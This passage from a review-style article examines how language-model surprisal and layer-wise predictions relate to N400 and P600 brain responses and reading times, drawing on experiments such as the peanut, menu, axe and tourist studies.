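The result for relatedness was less clear. The N400 to related endings such as "incorrect" was almost as small as the N400 to the expected endings, despite the large difference in cloze probability, and GPT-3's surprisal did not fully account for this. Adding similarity to the expected word improved the prediction slightly, but the improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

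### The peanut in love

Real-world plausibility can't explain every N400 result, because a story can make an impossible event expected. In a Dutch experiment by Nieuwland and van Berkum (2006), people read about a smiling peanut that danced and sang about a girl it had just met. In the final sentence, the peanut was either in love or salted. Although real peanuts are often salted and never in love, "in love" produced a smaller N400 than "salted".

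Nieuwland and van Berkum suggested that readers had built a mental model of the situation in which the peanut was a living character. In *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023) tested whether patterns in text could produce the same result. They ran all 60 original stories through six Dutch language models, with and without the text before the final sentence.

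Without the story, all six models gave words like "salted" lower surprisal than words like "in love". With the story, this advantage disappeared in four models. In the other two, Dutch versions of GPT-2, it reversed, as it had in people. When the researchers repeated the test with three sets of word vectors, the story reduced or removed the advantage of "salted" in all three and reversed it in two.

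The word-vector result is more surprising. An average of word vectors is the same whatever order the words come in, so it doesn't encode who sang to whom or whether the peanut was alive. Words such as "singing", "crazy" and "cute" are simply closer to "in love" than to "salted". The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that readers build mental models of a situation than it first seemed, although they may well do so.

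The Dutch result doesn't show that similarity to the context is a good general account of the N400, because the comparison checked only which of two words scored better on average. In the experiment with English sentences, the same kind of similarity score was much worse than surprisal at predicting individual responses.

### Senseless words that are related to the right one

After "The commuter drove to work in her", people expect "car". Neither "brakes" nor "poetry" makes sense, and nobody offers either in a cloze task, yet "brakes" produces a smaller N400 than "poetry". Many researchers have taken this as evidence of a separate process that activates related words, whether or not they could come next.

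Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, tested whether prediction alone could produce the effect. They used eight transformer models to calculate surprisal for sentences from three such experiments. In the experiment that included "full", "half" and "mild" as endings for "she is so…", all eight models gave the related senseless words lower surprisal than the unrelated ones. In the commuter experiment, all but BERT did. A system trained only to predict words can therefore assign higher probability to related words without a separate mechanism for association. The study compared only the direction of the effect, not its size.

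The preference for related words that makes models poor judges of plausibility therefore helps them predict the N400. A model without this preference would be better at scoring sentences about medicines discovering cures as implausible, but it might predict the N400 less well.

Word association has a limited effect in people too. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which, when people saw the words only as pairs, "aluminum" produced a much smaller N400 after "tin" than an unrelated word did. In senseless sentences, a related word reduced the N400 far less and for less time, and whether the sentence made sense had a much larger effect than association. This would be hard to explain if the N400 reflected only links between individual words.

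### Where surprisal gets the N400 wrong

The clearest failures involve grammar and the roles that people and things play in an event. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, ran the sentences from eleven published experiments through two recurrent networks. Surprisal usually differed between conditions in the same direction as the N400, including for typical against atypical words and sensible against senseless ones. It failed on several other contrasts:

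| Contrast | N400 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| "Few prosecutors accuse defendants" / "Most prosecutors accuse defendants" | Larger after "few" | No reliable difference |
| "The aunt heard that he…" / "The aunt heard that she…" | No reliable difference at the pronoun | Higher for "he" |
| "The murder had been witnessing…" / "The murder had been witnessed…" | No reliable difference | Higher for "witnessing" |
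| "entrusted the recipe carrots" / "entrusted the recipe to carrots" | No reliable difference | Higher without "to" |

In the first case, surprisal underpredicts the N400. Prosecutors typically accuse defendants, so "few" makes the sentence less plausible. People's responses to "defendants" changed accordingly, but the models' probabilities barely changed.

In the other three, surprisal predicts a larger N400 than readers show. A language model has to predict the exact form of a word, so "witnessing" gets a low probability where the grammar calls for "witnessed". The two forms share nearly all their meaning, and the N400 seems to depend mainly on that shared meaning. Grammatical violations of this kind often affect later responses, such as the P600, instead. "Witnessing" did produce a larger N400 when the subject had nothing to do with witnessing, as in a sentence about cough syrup.

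The N400 shows the same insensitivity in some grammatical sentences. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which "eat" did not produce a larger N400 after "For breakfast the eggs would only" than after "For breakfast the boys would only". In another, "menu" produced a similar response whether John had just entered a restaurant or just left it.

Both recurrent networks are old, and they were among the weakest predictors in the comparison with cloze. Better models might pick up the effect of "few". They are less likely to stop overpredicting the N400 for grammatical errors, because a model that has learned the grammar well should give "witnessing" a very low probability. *Strong Prediction* (2024) describes it as still an open question whether the surprisal of newer models could account for the small N400 when roles are reversed.

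### The first noun as the agent

Readers tend to assume that the first noun in a sentence is the agent, the one performing the action, until something shows otherwise. In the German clause "dass Julia alle grüßt", Julia greets everyone, but with the plural verb "grüßen", everyone greets Julia. Both readings are possible until the verb, which produces a larger N400 when Julia turns out to be the patient, the one acted on.

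Huber, Sauppe and colleagues (2024), in *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures*, reanalysed experiments in German, Hindi and Basque to test whether surprisal could explain the N400 responses. They used surprisal from recurrent networks and transformers, plus a second predictor that marked sentences in which readers would have to reinterpret an ambiguous first noun as the patient (the one acted on). In all three languages, the best statistical model included both predictors.

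| Language | How often a noun without special marking is a patient | Strongest effect of reinterpreting the noun | Strongest effect of surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Rarely | 0.95 microvolts | 6.6 microvolts |
| Hindi | Sometimes | 0.46 microvolts | 0.99 microvolts |
| Basque | Often | 1.33 microvolts | 2.43 microvolts |

The surprisal column compares verbs two standard deviations above the mean with verbs two below it. A narrower comparison would give smaller figures, so the table doesn't show the absolute importance of each predictor. The differences between languages are more informative. In German, a model can learn from text that an unmarked noun is usually an agent, and surprisal captured most of the effect. In Basque, where such nouns are often patients, the agent preference contributed relatively more.

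Huber and colleagues think the preference comes from how people understand events in general, rather than from experience with a particular language. Their best argument comes from Äiwoo, an Oceanic language whose basic word order puts the patient first. An earlier study still found a larger N400 when a first noun referring to a person turned out to be the patient. But the effect reversed when the noun referred to something inanimate, so the preference isn't absolute.

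The language models are the weaker point. The Hindi recurrent network could not distinguish grammatical sentences from scrambled ones, and the transformers were small by current standards. A stronger model might account for some of the effect that Huber and colleagues attribute to the agent preference. To do so, it would need to give nouns like "Julia" the same temporary interpretation that readers do, even in languages where the text offers little evidence for it.

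### Four accounts of the N400

These results bear on an older dispute about what the brain is doing during the N400.

| Account | What a larger N400 reflects | A result in its favour | A result it has trouble explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of words | The reader considered the word less likely | Surprisal predicts individual responses better than cloze or similarity does | "Witnessing" has high surprisal but a small N400 after "The murder had been" |
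| Retrieval of meaning | More of the word's meaning remains to be retrieved from memory | "Brakes" produces a smaller N400 than "poetry" when the reader expects "car" | "Grüßen" produces a larger N400 than "grüßt", though both mean "greet" |
| Integration | The word's meaning is harder to combine with the rest of the sentence | Implausible words produce larger N400s | "Eat" produces a small N400 after "the eggs would only" |
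| Change in a representation of meaning | The word changes the reader's idea of the event more | A measure of this change improves on surprisal | Surprisal also improves on the measure of change |

The first two accounts are compatible, because predicting a word can make its meaning easier to retrieve. Frank and colleagues interpret their result this way because they saw no obvious reason why a word with high surprisal should be harder to integrate, given that their models had little information about meaning. Michaelov and colleagues likewise describe the N400 as the activation a word still requires beyond what prediction has already provided.

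Most people expect "month" after "The bill was due at the end of the", and "hour" produces a large N400. An unlikely word produces an N400 of similar size even when readers had no strong expectation, so prediction in this sense doesn't mean that the brain reacts to a broken expectation. Surprisal fits this pattern because it depends only on the probability of the word that appears.

Integration is the hardest of the four explanations to defend as a complete one. A sentence in which eggs eat breakfast should be very hard to interpret sensibly, yet the N400 stays small. In one influential model, the N400 therefore reflects retrieval and the P600 reflects integration. The agent preference complicates that division, because reinterpreting who greeted whom looks more like integration than retrieval.

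Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024), in *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, tested the fourth account directly. They trained a network to work out who did what in a sentence, word by word. After "The boy opened", for example, it had to identify the boy as the agent and estimate what he had opened. They measured how much each new word changed the network's internal state, a list of 1,200 numbers:

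update = average of |state after the word − state before the word|

For comparison, they trained a similar network on the same text, about 8 million tokens, to predict the next word. They then used both networks to predict the N400 in the recordings from Frank and colleagues. Adding the update to a regression with surprisal improved it by 24.7, and adding surprisal to a regression with the update improved it by 8.0. The two measures correlated at only 0.16, so each explained part of the N400 that the other did not.

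This is evidence against explaining the N400 by surprisal alone, but the surprisal came from a small network, and a better language model might leave less for the update to explain. Lopopolo and Rabovsky also deliberately did not control for word frequency and position, arguing that a theory of the N400 should account for their effects. That is reasonable for testing their theory as a whole, but some of what the update explains may be an effect of word frequency.

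A link between surprisal and the N400 doesn't show whether the N400 reflects predicting words or updating an interpretation. Levy showed that a word's surprisal equals the size of the change it causes in a reader's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. Lopopolo and Rabovsky acknowledge the similarity to their own account, though their network tracks the roles in an event rather than sentence structure.

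Timing could help separate the effects of surprisal and update. If the brain first compares a word with its predictions and then revises its interpretation, the surprisal effect should come earlier. In the combined data, the surprisal effect had its midpoint at 392 milliseconds and the update effect at 492. But when the researchers calculated the midpoints separately for each of the 24 participants, the average gap was only 24 milliseconds and was not statistically significant.

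## Why does improving a model help with the N400 but not with reading times?

Once language models have trained on about two billion tokens, further training makes them better at predicting the N400 but worse at predicting reading times. Michaelov and Bergen (2026) showed this in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* by testing the same models on both kinds of data. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at points in training from zero to 300 billion tokens. The human data came from nine N400 studies and four reading-time datasets, two from eye tracking and two from self-paced reading.

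They used each model's surprisal to predict the human data in mixed-effects regressions and measured the fit by AIC. They then tested whether the fit changed with model size and amount of training.

| Human measure | Stage of training | What changes | Effect on fit | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | First 2 billion tokens | More training | Better | 10.21 | 0.0299 |
| Reading time | Later | More training | Worse | 10.19 | 0.0299 |
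| Reading time | Later | Larger model | Worse | 11.20 | 0.0254 |
| N400 | First 2 billion tokens | More training | None (fit stays poor) | – | – |
| N400 | Later | More training | Better | 24.02 | 0.0001 |
| N400 | Later | Larger model | Better | 24.31 | <0.0001 |
| N400 | Later | Both together | Training helps larger models more | 8.87 | 0.0439 |

The χ² values measure the strength of the evidence for each trend, not the size of the trend. A value of 10.21 would normally give a p-value of about 0.001, so the published p-values evidently include a correction for multiple tests. The evidence is weaker for the reading-time trends than for the N400 trends, but earlier studies had found the same reversal.

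### Surface statistics and meaning

Michaelov and Bergen also compared the models' progress on standard language benchmarks. Simple next-word prediction improved most during the first two billion tokens of training. After that, the models got increasingly better at producing text that makes sense. Reading times therefore seem to depend on surface statistics, such as which words commonly follow each other, while the N400 seems to depend more on meaning.

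The evidence for this interpretation is that two timelines match, but any other ability that develops late in training would also improve alongside the fit to the N400. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026), a study of sentence completions, gives the interpretation some independent support. In that study, larger models depended less on which words tend to occur together, and their predictions were closer in meaning to the words people supplied.

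The N400 may not strictly follow meaning, since mere association between words also reduces it. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal*, found that association also distorts models' surprisal, especially in smaller models, but that surprisal only partly accounted for association's effects on the N400.

Oh and Linzen argue that large models know and remember too much to resemble readers. This is the simplest explanation of inverse scaling, but the N400 result is also a problem for it. If people's expectations are poorer than a large model's, that should show up in the N400 as well as in reading times. However, typical N400 experiments use single sentences written for the experiment, which give a model little chance to use obscure facts or a long memory. The two measures could therefore differ partly because they were collected on different kinds of text.

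### The measure or the text?

*Revenge of the Fallen?* covers all four of these reading-time datasets and six of the nine N400 studies. It adds two more reading datasets, one of which doesn't follow the pattern. The table shows how the fit changed with model size.

| Measure | Text | Datasets | Fit of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| N400 | Constructed sentences | 6 | Better on 4, no reliable trend on 2 |
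| Self-paced reading | Constructed sentences | 1 | Better |
| Self-paced reading | Connected text | 2 | Worse on 1, probably worse on the other |
| Go-past time | Connected text | 2 | Worse on both |
| Maze time | Connected text | 1 | Worse |

The exception is the self-paced reading data of Brothers and Kuperberg, who constructed sentences that made the same words more or less predictable. Models that predicted text better, as measured by perplexity, also predicted these reading times better. This trend was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the trend with model size was not. Unlike in the other datasets, the times were not converted to logarithms, and each one covers three words. The study suggests that the constructed sentences are a more likely explanation than these differences, because surprisal for the first word alone predicted the three-word times slightly better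 than surprisal for all three.

One dataset can't settle the question, but it shows that inverse scaling does not hold for all reading-time data. The table also has no N400 data for connected text, so we can't tell from it whether larger models still predict the N400 better on ordinary text.

*Revenge of the Fallen?* mainly set out to compare transformers with recurrent networks. Unlike transformers, recurrent networks have to compress earlier text, so their memory is closer to a human reader's. The study used Pythia, a transformer, and two modern recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, at sizes from about 130 million to 3 billion parameters. All the models had trained on the same collection of text.

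The best-fitting model was recurrent on each of the six N400 datasets, but with only 14 models, no difference between architectures was significant after correction. Pythia did best on the two eye-tracking datasets, and Mamba was significantly worse. So the recurrent models, whose memory is more human-like, were if anything worse at predicting eye movements.

Model design mostly had a small effect compared with model size, and on most datasets all three designs showed the same trend as size increased. Inverse scaling is therefore unlikely to come only from a transformer's perfect access to earlier words.

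### Too fast for meaning?

Michaelov and Levy suggest that reading times might depend on surface statistics because the eyes move on before the brain has finished processing the meaning. They base this argument on three figures.

- Readers spend less than 250 milliseconds on an average word during the first pass.
- Planning an eye movement takes at least 110 to 150 milliseconds.
- The movement itself takes 20 to 40 milliseconds.

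Suppose a reader's eyes land on "needed" at time zero and stay for 250 milliseconds. They reach the next word, "rest", at 290 milliseconds and leave it at 540. If planning an eye movement takes 110 milliseconds, the reader began planning to leave "rest" at 430 milliseconds. Michaelov and Levy put the latest possible time at 450. Both times fall within the N400 window for "needed" (300 to 500 milliseconds) and before later responses such as the P600. At 430 milliseconds, the reader has been looking at "rest" for only 140 milliseconds.

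Readers therefore haven't fully interpreted the previous word when they decide to move on from the current one. They can still make an n-gram prediction at that point because it only requires them to have identified the preceding words.

The same reasoning can extend to slower eye-tracking measures because they mostly consist of first-pass time. In both collections that Michaelov and Levy analysed, more than 80% of the words were never revisited after the first pass, so their total reading time is the same as their first-pass time.

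The argument allows for more than n-grams, though. The reader had another 290 milliseconds to process the word before "needed", so its N400 was over by the time the reader planned to leave "rest". Readers could therefore combine the meaning of the sentence up to that word with the identity of the last word or two. They can also preview a word before their eyes reach it, which gives them more time than these figures include.

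Self-paced reading is harder to explain by timing, and Michaelov and Levy tested only eye tracking. Suppose a reader takes 350 milliseconds per word and needs 150 to prepare a key press. The reader presses the key to remove the current word 700 milliseconds after the previous word appeared, and starts preparing that press at 550 milliseconds, when the previous word's N400 is over. If timing were the whole explanation, larger models should be at less of a disadvantage here than in eye tracking. But they clearly fit the self-paced reading times in the Natural Stories Corpus worse than smaller models do.

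The argument can still hold if people press the key partly to keep a steady rhythm, before they have made full use of the word. But then it depends on what the task allows people to do as well as on how many milliseconds pass.

That defence is difficult to maintain because larger models predicted Maze times for the same stories worse than smaller ones did, even though the Maze task forces people to use the context.

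### Reading predictions from inside the model

Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) argue instead that the apparent conflict between reading times and the N400 comes from taking surprisal only from a model's last layer.

A transformer normally turns only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies this final step early, to the hidden state h after layer l:

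p(w at layer l) = softmax(W · norm(h))[w]

Here "norm" is the network's final rescaling step, W is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer l.

Early layers may encode information in a form that the final step can't decode properly. The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a separate linear transformation to each layer's hidden state before that step. Training uses no human data and adjusts each transformation to bring its layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

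Kuribayashi and colleagues used the logit lens on 21 models and the tuned lens on 14 of them. They calculated surprisal at every layer and measured how much it helped predict the human data. Several of their datasets contain different measures for the same text, so differences between those measures can't be due to differences in the text. The table gives the average gain in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, for the first and last fifths of the layers. Gains can be compared only within the same row and the same lens.

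| Text | Measure | Logit lens, first fifth | Logit lens, last fifth | Tuned lens, first fifth | Tuned lens, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 7.1 | 16.9 | 6.3 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 1.6 | 31.8 | 9.7 | 39.6 |
| UCL (sentences from novels) | Self-paced reading | 24.5 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| UCL | First-pass time | 22.6 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 5.6 |
| UCL | N400 | 57.5 | 32.3 | 11.3 | 37.1 |
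| Filler sentences | Self-paced reading | 7.4 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| Filler sentences | First-pass time | 8.9 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| Filler sentences | Maze | 4.7 | 83.2 | 10.0 | 88.6 |

For Natural Stories, early layers predict self-paced reading best and late layers predict Maze times best, although the words are the same. In the UCL data, the tuned lens gives a similar contrast between the two reading measures and the N400. Differences in the text therefore can't be the only reason the measures differ.

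Across all the datasets, self-paced reading times and first-pass times did not differ significantly in the depth of the layers that best predicted them, even though self-paced reading is slower. Deeper layers best predicted both the N400 and Maze times. This supports the idea that the task matters more than the timing of the response.

The N400 results are less consistent than the summary suggests. With the logit lens, the earliest layers predicted the UCL N400 best, which may be because that lens works poorly on early layers. The earliest layers also best predicted the recordings of Wlotko and Federmeier (2012), under both lenses. The middle layers best predicted two other N400 datasets, including the one with the vacation sentences. The filler sentences, which served as padding in an earlier experiment, are an exception among the reading-time results, because later layers better predicted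 even their self-paced reading and first-pass times.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found that larger models generally fit the human data at least as well as smaller ones when they used each model's best layer instead of its last. In models with at least a billion parameters, typically about 80% of the internal layers fit the same reading times better than any last layer in the model family did, so the finding doesn't depend on just a few layers. However, larger models usually have more layers to choose from, and the researchers chose the best layers using the same data they used to measure fit.

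Two exceptions remained. Larger models still predicted the Maze times for Natural Stories worse than smaller models did, whichever layer was used. In a separate test on first-pass times in 13 languages, larger models also still did worse in several.

### How deep a prediction forms

Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, tested the link between layers and reading in more detail by comparing first-pass time with total time for the same readers and texts. The readers were non-native English speakers who read 12 short encyclopedia-style passages in English. For each of 12 models, Hayakawa and Saggion calculated the average depth of the layers that predicted reading times, giving more weight to layers that predicted them better. Depth ranges from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top.

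Among the quarter of readers with the largest vocabularies, total time matched deeper layers than first-pass time did in all 12 models, by 0.05 on average. Among the quarter with the smallest vocabularies, it did so in 10 models, and the average difference was 0.03. These differences are small, but they fit the timing argument, because total time includes later looks at a word.

The first-pass times of the readers with smaller vocabularies also tended to match deeper layers. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that people who recognise words less easily rely more on context. On passages left out of the fitting, the best internal layer usually did slightly better than the last one.

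A model can also settle on its prediction earlier for some words than for others. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, measured this for each word with the tuned lens:

depth = Σ (position of step × change in surprisal at that step) / Σ (change in surprisal at that step)

Rises and falls in surprisal both count as positive changes. Suppose two words in a four-layer network both start at 12 bits of surprisal and end at 4. One drops by 6 bits at the first layer and 2 at the second, which gives a depth of 0.19. The other drops by 2 bits at the third layer and 6 at the fourth, which gives a depth of 0.81. Surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for both words.

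Across eight collections of English reading times and ten models, people read the late-settling words, and the words after them, more slowly. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the effect. The effect added only about 2% of what surprisal contributes, and for the GPT-2 models it almost disappeared without one collection of newspaper articles. Reading time may therefore partly reflect how much work a prediction takes, but the effect is too small to explain why larger models fit reading times worse.

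Brain recordings suggest a similar ordering. Neuroscience News describes a study that recorded from electrodes on the surface of the brain while people listened to a 30-minute story. Deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and Llama-2 matched later brain activity.

Such studies predict brain activity from the hidden states themselves, which makes models of different sizes hard to compare, because a larger model's hidden state contains more numbers and can therefore fit the data more easily. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that larger Pythia models predicted nearly every dataset better even before any training. Comparisons between layers of one model avoid this problem because the layers' hidden states have the same length, as does surprisal because it is a single number per word.

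The rule that fast measures match early layers and slow ones match late layers holds mainly for easy text. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing* (2026), Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues examined sentences with difficult grammar and found that deeper layers estimated people's effort better, even in self-paced reading.

### Do the two answers conflict?

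The two explanations are largely compatible for reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles two-word n-gram surprisal, and that the resemblance weakens steadily in deeper layers. Early layers also made the greatest difference for long and rare words, whose reading times large models tend to underestimate. A large model's early layers and a small or briefly trained model's output may therefore predict ordinary reading well because both rely on shallow statistics.

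Michaelov and Bergen conclude that a model that fits one human measure well won't necessarily fit another. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain human-like predictions for both measures, but in different layers. Both conclusions can be true. Choosing a different layer for each measure removes most of the disadvantage of large models, but needing different layers confirms that the measures reflect different things.

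Neither answer explains the Maze times for Natural Stories. Within a model, the late layers fit these times best, which suggests that people use a lot of context. But larger models, which use context better, fit them worse at every depth. Moving to a later layer evidently doesn't change the predictions in the same way as moving to a larger model.

This may be because these are whole stories, in which large models benefit from better memory for earlier text. Kuribayashi and colleagues report no such exception for the Maze times on the filler sentences, where there is no long story to remember. A direct test would collect Maze times for the same sentences with and without the preceding story, and check whether larger models fit the times less well only when the story is present.

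## Do reading times and brain responses agree about implausible sentences?

Reading times and the N400 can disagree when an implausible word is closely related to its context. People slow down after the word, but its N400 is no larger than that of a sensible word. The P600, a later positive shift, is larger instead.

In a simple implausible sentence such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", the last word is implausible, unpredictable and unrelated to bread, so any of the three could explain a larger N400. To separate implausibility from unrelatedness, researchers write sentences in which a word makes no sense but is still related to its context.

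### Leaving the restaurant

In a 2019 experiment, Delogu, Brouwer and Crocker had 26 people read short German texts. Krieger and colleagues, who reanalysed the recordings, give an example text whose three versions all continue with "Before long, he opened the menu".

| Opening | Does "menu" make sense? | Is it related to the opening? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John entered the restaurant." | Yes | Yes | Small | Small |
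| "John left the restaurant." | No | Yes | Small | Larger |
| "John entered the apartment." | No | No | Larger | Larger, after a correction |

Participants in a separate test rated sentences in which John opens the menu after leaving the restaurant as less plausible than those in which he has just arrived, but the N400 was the same in both cases.

The apartment sentences needed a correction because the N400 and the P600 can cancel out. An electrode picks up the sum of all the voltages at its place on the scalp, so a strong negative shift that lasts beyond 600 milliseconds can hide a positive one. In the uncorrected recordings, "menu" produced a larger P600 after "apartment" only at the very back of the head. To separate the two responses, later analyses fitted a regression to the voltage at each moment:

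voltage = β₀ + β₁·plausibility + β₂·association + error

They then set association to its average value for every sentence and recalculated the voltages, which left only the effect of plausibility. Both implausible versions now showed a larger P600 than the plausible one.

This correction assumes that plausibility has the same effect whether or not the word is related to its context. If the regression includes a P600 effect after "left the restaurant", it will therefore tend to predict one after "entered the apartment" too. Comparing entering with leaving the restaurant gives stronger evidence because it doesn't need the correction.

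### Reversed roles

A sentence can also stop making sense when its participants swap roles. In the Dutch phrase "De vos die op de stroper joeg", a fox hunts a poacher. In *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension*, Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment in which the verb produced about the same N400 as when the poacher hunted the fox, but a larger P600.

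*Decomposition of surprisal* (Li and Futrell, 2024) lists similar results in English. "Served" produced a larger P600 after "which waitress the customer had" than after "which customer the waitress had". "Devouring" produced a larger P600 in "The hearty meal was devouring" but a larger N400 in "The dusty tabletop was devouring".

Multi-stream models explain this with two parallel processes. One quickly combines the words into the most sensible event, largely ignoring grammar, and produces a reading in which the meal was devoured. The other follows the grammar and produces a reading in which the meal did the devouring. The N400 stays small because the quick process finds a sensible event, and the P600 grows because the two readings conflict. A tabletop can neither eat nor be food, so the quick process finds no sensible event and the N400 grows.

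The retrieval-integration account, which Aurnhammer and colleagues favour, needs only one process with two steps:

retrieve(word form, context) → word meaning [N400]

integrate(word meaning, context) → updated sentence meaning [P600]

Retrieving a word's meaning from memory is easier when the reader expects the word or has just read related words. Reading "meal" therefore makes "devouring" easier to retrieve, whether the meal is eating or being eaten, while "tabletop" doesn't. Integrating the word's meaning into the sentence is harder when the result is unlikely given what the reader has understood so far, however easily the reader retrieved it.

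Multi-stream models and the retrieval-integration account both fit the reversed-role results. They differ on implausible sentences that have no sensible alternative reading but contain a word that is easy to retrieve. Multi-stream models predict a larger N400 for these sentences, and the retrieval-integration account predicts a larger P600.

### The same sentences in two tasks

The 2021 study by Aurnhammer and colleagues varied expectedness and association independently, using 120 German sentences in four versions each. In one sentence, a lumberjack either sharpened or ate an axe, and a clause before "the axe" mentioned either wood or a film. In German word order, one version reads "Yesterday sharpened the lumberjack, before he the wood stacked, the axe".

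The table gives averages over all the sentences and uses this one as the example. Participants rated the association between the noun in the clause and the critical word on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Verb | Clause in between | Cloze probability | Association | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sharpened | stacked the wood | 67% | 6.3 | Smallest | Small |
| sharpened | watched the film | 64% | 2.1 | Slightly larger | Small |
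| ate | stacked the wood | 0.8% | 6.3 | Larger | Larger |
| ate | watched the film | 0.8% | 2.1 | Largest | Larger |

The brain recordings came from 40 people. Both expectedness and association affected the N400, but only expectedness affected the P600.

Another 48 people read the same sentences in an online self-paced reading task. They read the word after "axe" more slowly if "axe" was unexpected, and also if it was unrelated to the clause. One word later, only expectedness still affected reading time. This order resembles that of the brain responses, in which association affects the N400 but not the later P600. Aurnhammer and colleagues suggest that the earlier slowing reflects retrieval and the later slowing reflects integration, though they call this speculative.

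The two "sharpened" versions also give some evidence that predictability doesn't fully explain N400 effects. Their average cloze probabilities, 67% and 64%, differ by less than 0.1 bits of surprisal, but the N400 was larger after the film than after the wood. Cloze is fairly reliable for words this predictable, so association probably had its own effect.

The evidence that association doesn't affect the P600 is less complete. The study varied the relation between "axe" and the clause, but "axe" is also more closely related to "sharpened" than to "ate". Across the sentences, association with the main verb had a correlation of 0.85 with cloze probability. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of expectedness from that of association with the verb, which could account for part of the P600 effect.

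In *The P600 as a continuous index of integration effort*, Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues (2023) removed differences in retrieval by repeating the critical word. Each of their 60 items began with a short story that mentioned the word three or four times. In one, a tourist tries to take a heavy suitcase onto a plane. The versions of each item differed only in the verb of the final sentence. The table's ratings run from 1 (not plausible) to 7 (very plausible), and its figures are again averages over all items.

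| Final sentence | Plausibility | Cloze probability of "tourist" | Cloze probability of "suitcase" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Then the lady dismissed the tourist" | 5.8 | 80% | 5% |
| "Then the lady weighed the tourist" | 3.7 | 9% | 78% |
| "Then the lady signed the tourist" | 1.4 | 2% | 3% |

The study began with self-paced reading by 42 people. Two words after "tourist", reading times were shortest for "dismissed", longer for "weighed" and longest for "signed". In German the verb comes before "tourist", and readers of the "signed" version had already slowed down by the time they reached the article before the noun. When the researchers adjusted for this earlier slowing, plausibility no longer predicted reading times on "tourist", but it still predicted them on the next two words.

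Brain recordings from 30 other people showed the same three steps in the P600 between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds. The individual plausibility ratings predicted the size of the P600 but did not predict the N400. This is a problem for multi-stream models, which predict a larger N400 for "signed the tourist" because the phrase has no obvious sensible alternative.

The N400 may still vary with plausibility in other contexts, even though it was flat in this experiment. Repetition had made "tourist" very easy to retrieve in all three versions. The experiment adapted an earlier one by Nieuwland and van Berkum (2005), in which people heard either "the woman told the tourist" or "the woman told the suitcase" after a similar story. The N400 did not differ there either, but it did when people heard similar sentences without the story.

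"Weighed the tourist" also produced a negative shift between about 250 and 400 milliseconds, which overlaps with the usual N400 window. Aurnhammer and colleagues attribute the shift to the absence of "suitcase", which readers strongly expected, and argue that it ended too early to be an N400. If it was an N400, then the N400 in this experiment responded to a failed expectation, though still not to plausibility.

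The experiment also does not separate plausibility from predictability. The cloze probability of "tourist" also fell in steps, from 80% to 9% to 2%, and it correlated with the plausibility ratings at 0.79. The steps in reading times and the P600 could therefore reflect either one. This matters little under the retrieval-integration account, because an implausible meaning is also unexpected, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the P600 to measure plausibility alone.

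### Plausibility in the N400 window

A second analysis of the recordings from nine British laboratories found that plausibility can affect the N400. Participants had read sentences such as "You never forget how to ride a bicycle" or "You never forget how to ride an elephant". The analysis fitted a separate regression for each electrode every 4 milliseconds, with cloze probability, plausibility ratings and similarity to the context as predictors.

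Predictability affected the voltage from about 200 milliseconds after the noun, peaking at about 330 milliseconds. Plausibility had a smaller effect, which became clear at about 350 milliseconds and lasted until about 650. Similarity to the context had no reliable effect in the N400 window. The N400 may therefore reflect two overlapping processes, in which the brain first activates a word's meaning and then begins to combine it with the sentence. A strict version of the retrieval-integration account, by contrast, assigns all the combining to the P600.

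This analysis used cloze rather than a model's surprisal, so the plausibility ratings may have picked up differences in probability that cloze missed, as Michaelov and colleagues argue about earlier work. That could explain why plausibility had an effect, but it doesn't as easily explain why the effect came later than that of cloze if both reflected predictability.

The unexpected nouns were rated 3.8 out of 7 for plausibility on average, so most were odd rather than senseless. The result doesn't directly contradict the flat N400 in the tourist experiment, where many sentences were much less plausible and the critical word was already familiar from the story.

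### Surprising or senseless?

The N400 can also look similar for unexpected words whether they are plausible or implausible. Aurnhammer and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which DeLong and colleagues compared expected words with fairly plausible unexpected words and implausible ones. Both kinds of unexpected word produced a larger N400 than the expected words. They differed only in their late positive shifts, which appeared toward the front of the head after plausible words and toward the back after implausible ones.

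In the tourist experiment, a regression suggested that "weighed the tourist" produced both late positive shifts. The shift at the back of the head was associated with the tourist's low plausibility as something to weigh. The shift at the front left, which was not statistically significant, was associated with the strong expectation of "suitcase". If both shifts can occur together, the division between them in earlier work may partly reflect a large N400 hiding some of the positive voltage.

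### Which response does surprisal match?

Krieger and colleagues tested whether language models reproduce these patterns, using the recordings from the menu, axe and tourist experiments. They calculated surprisal with three German models: two versions of GPT-2, with 176 million and 876 million parameters, and LeoLM, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion.

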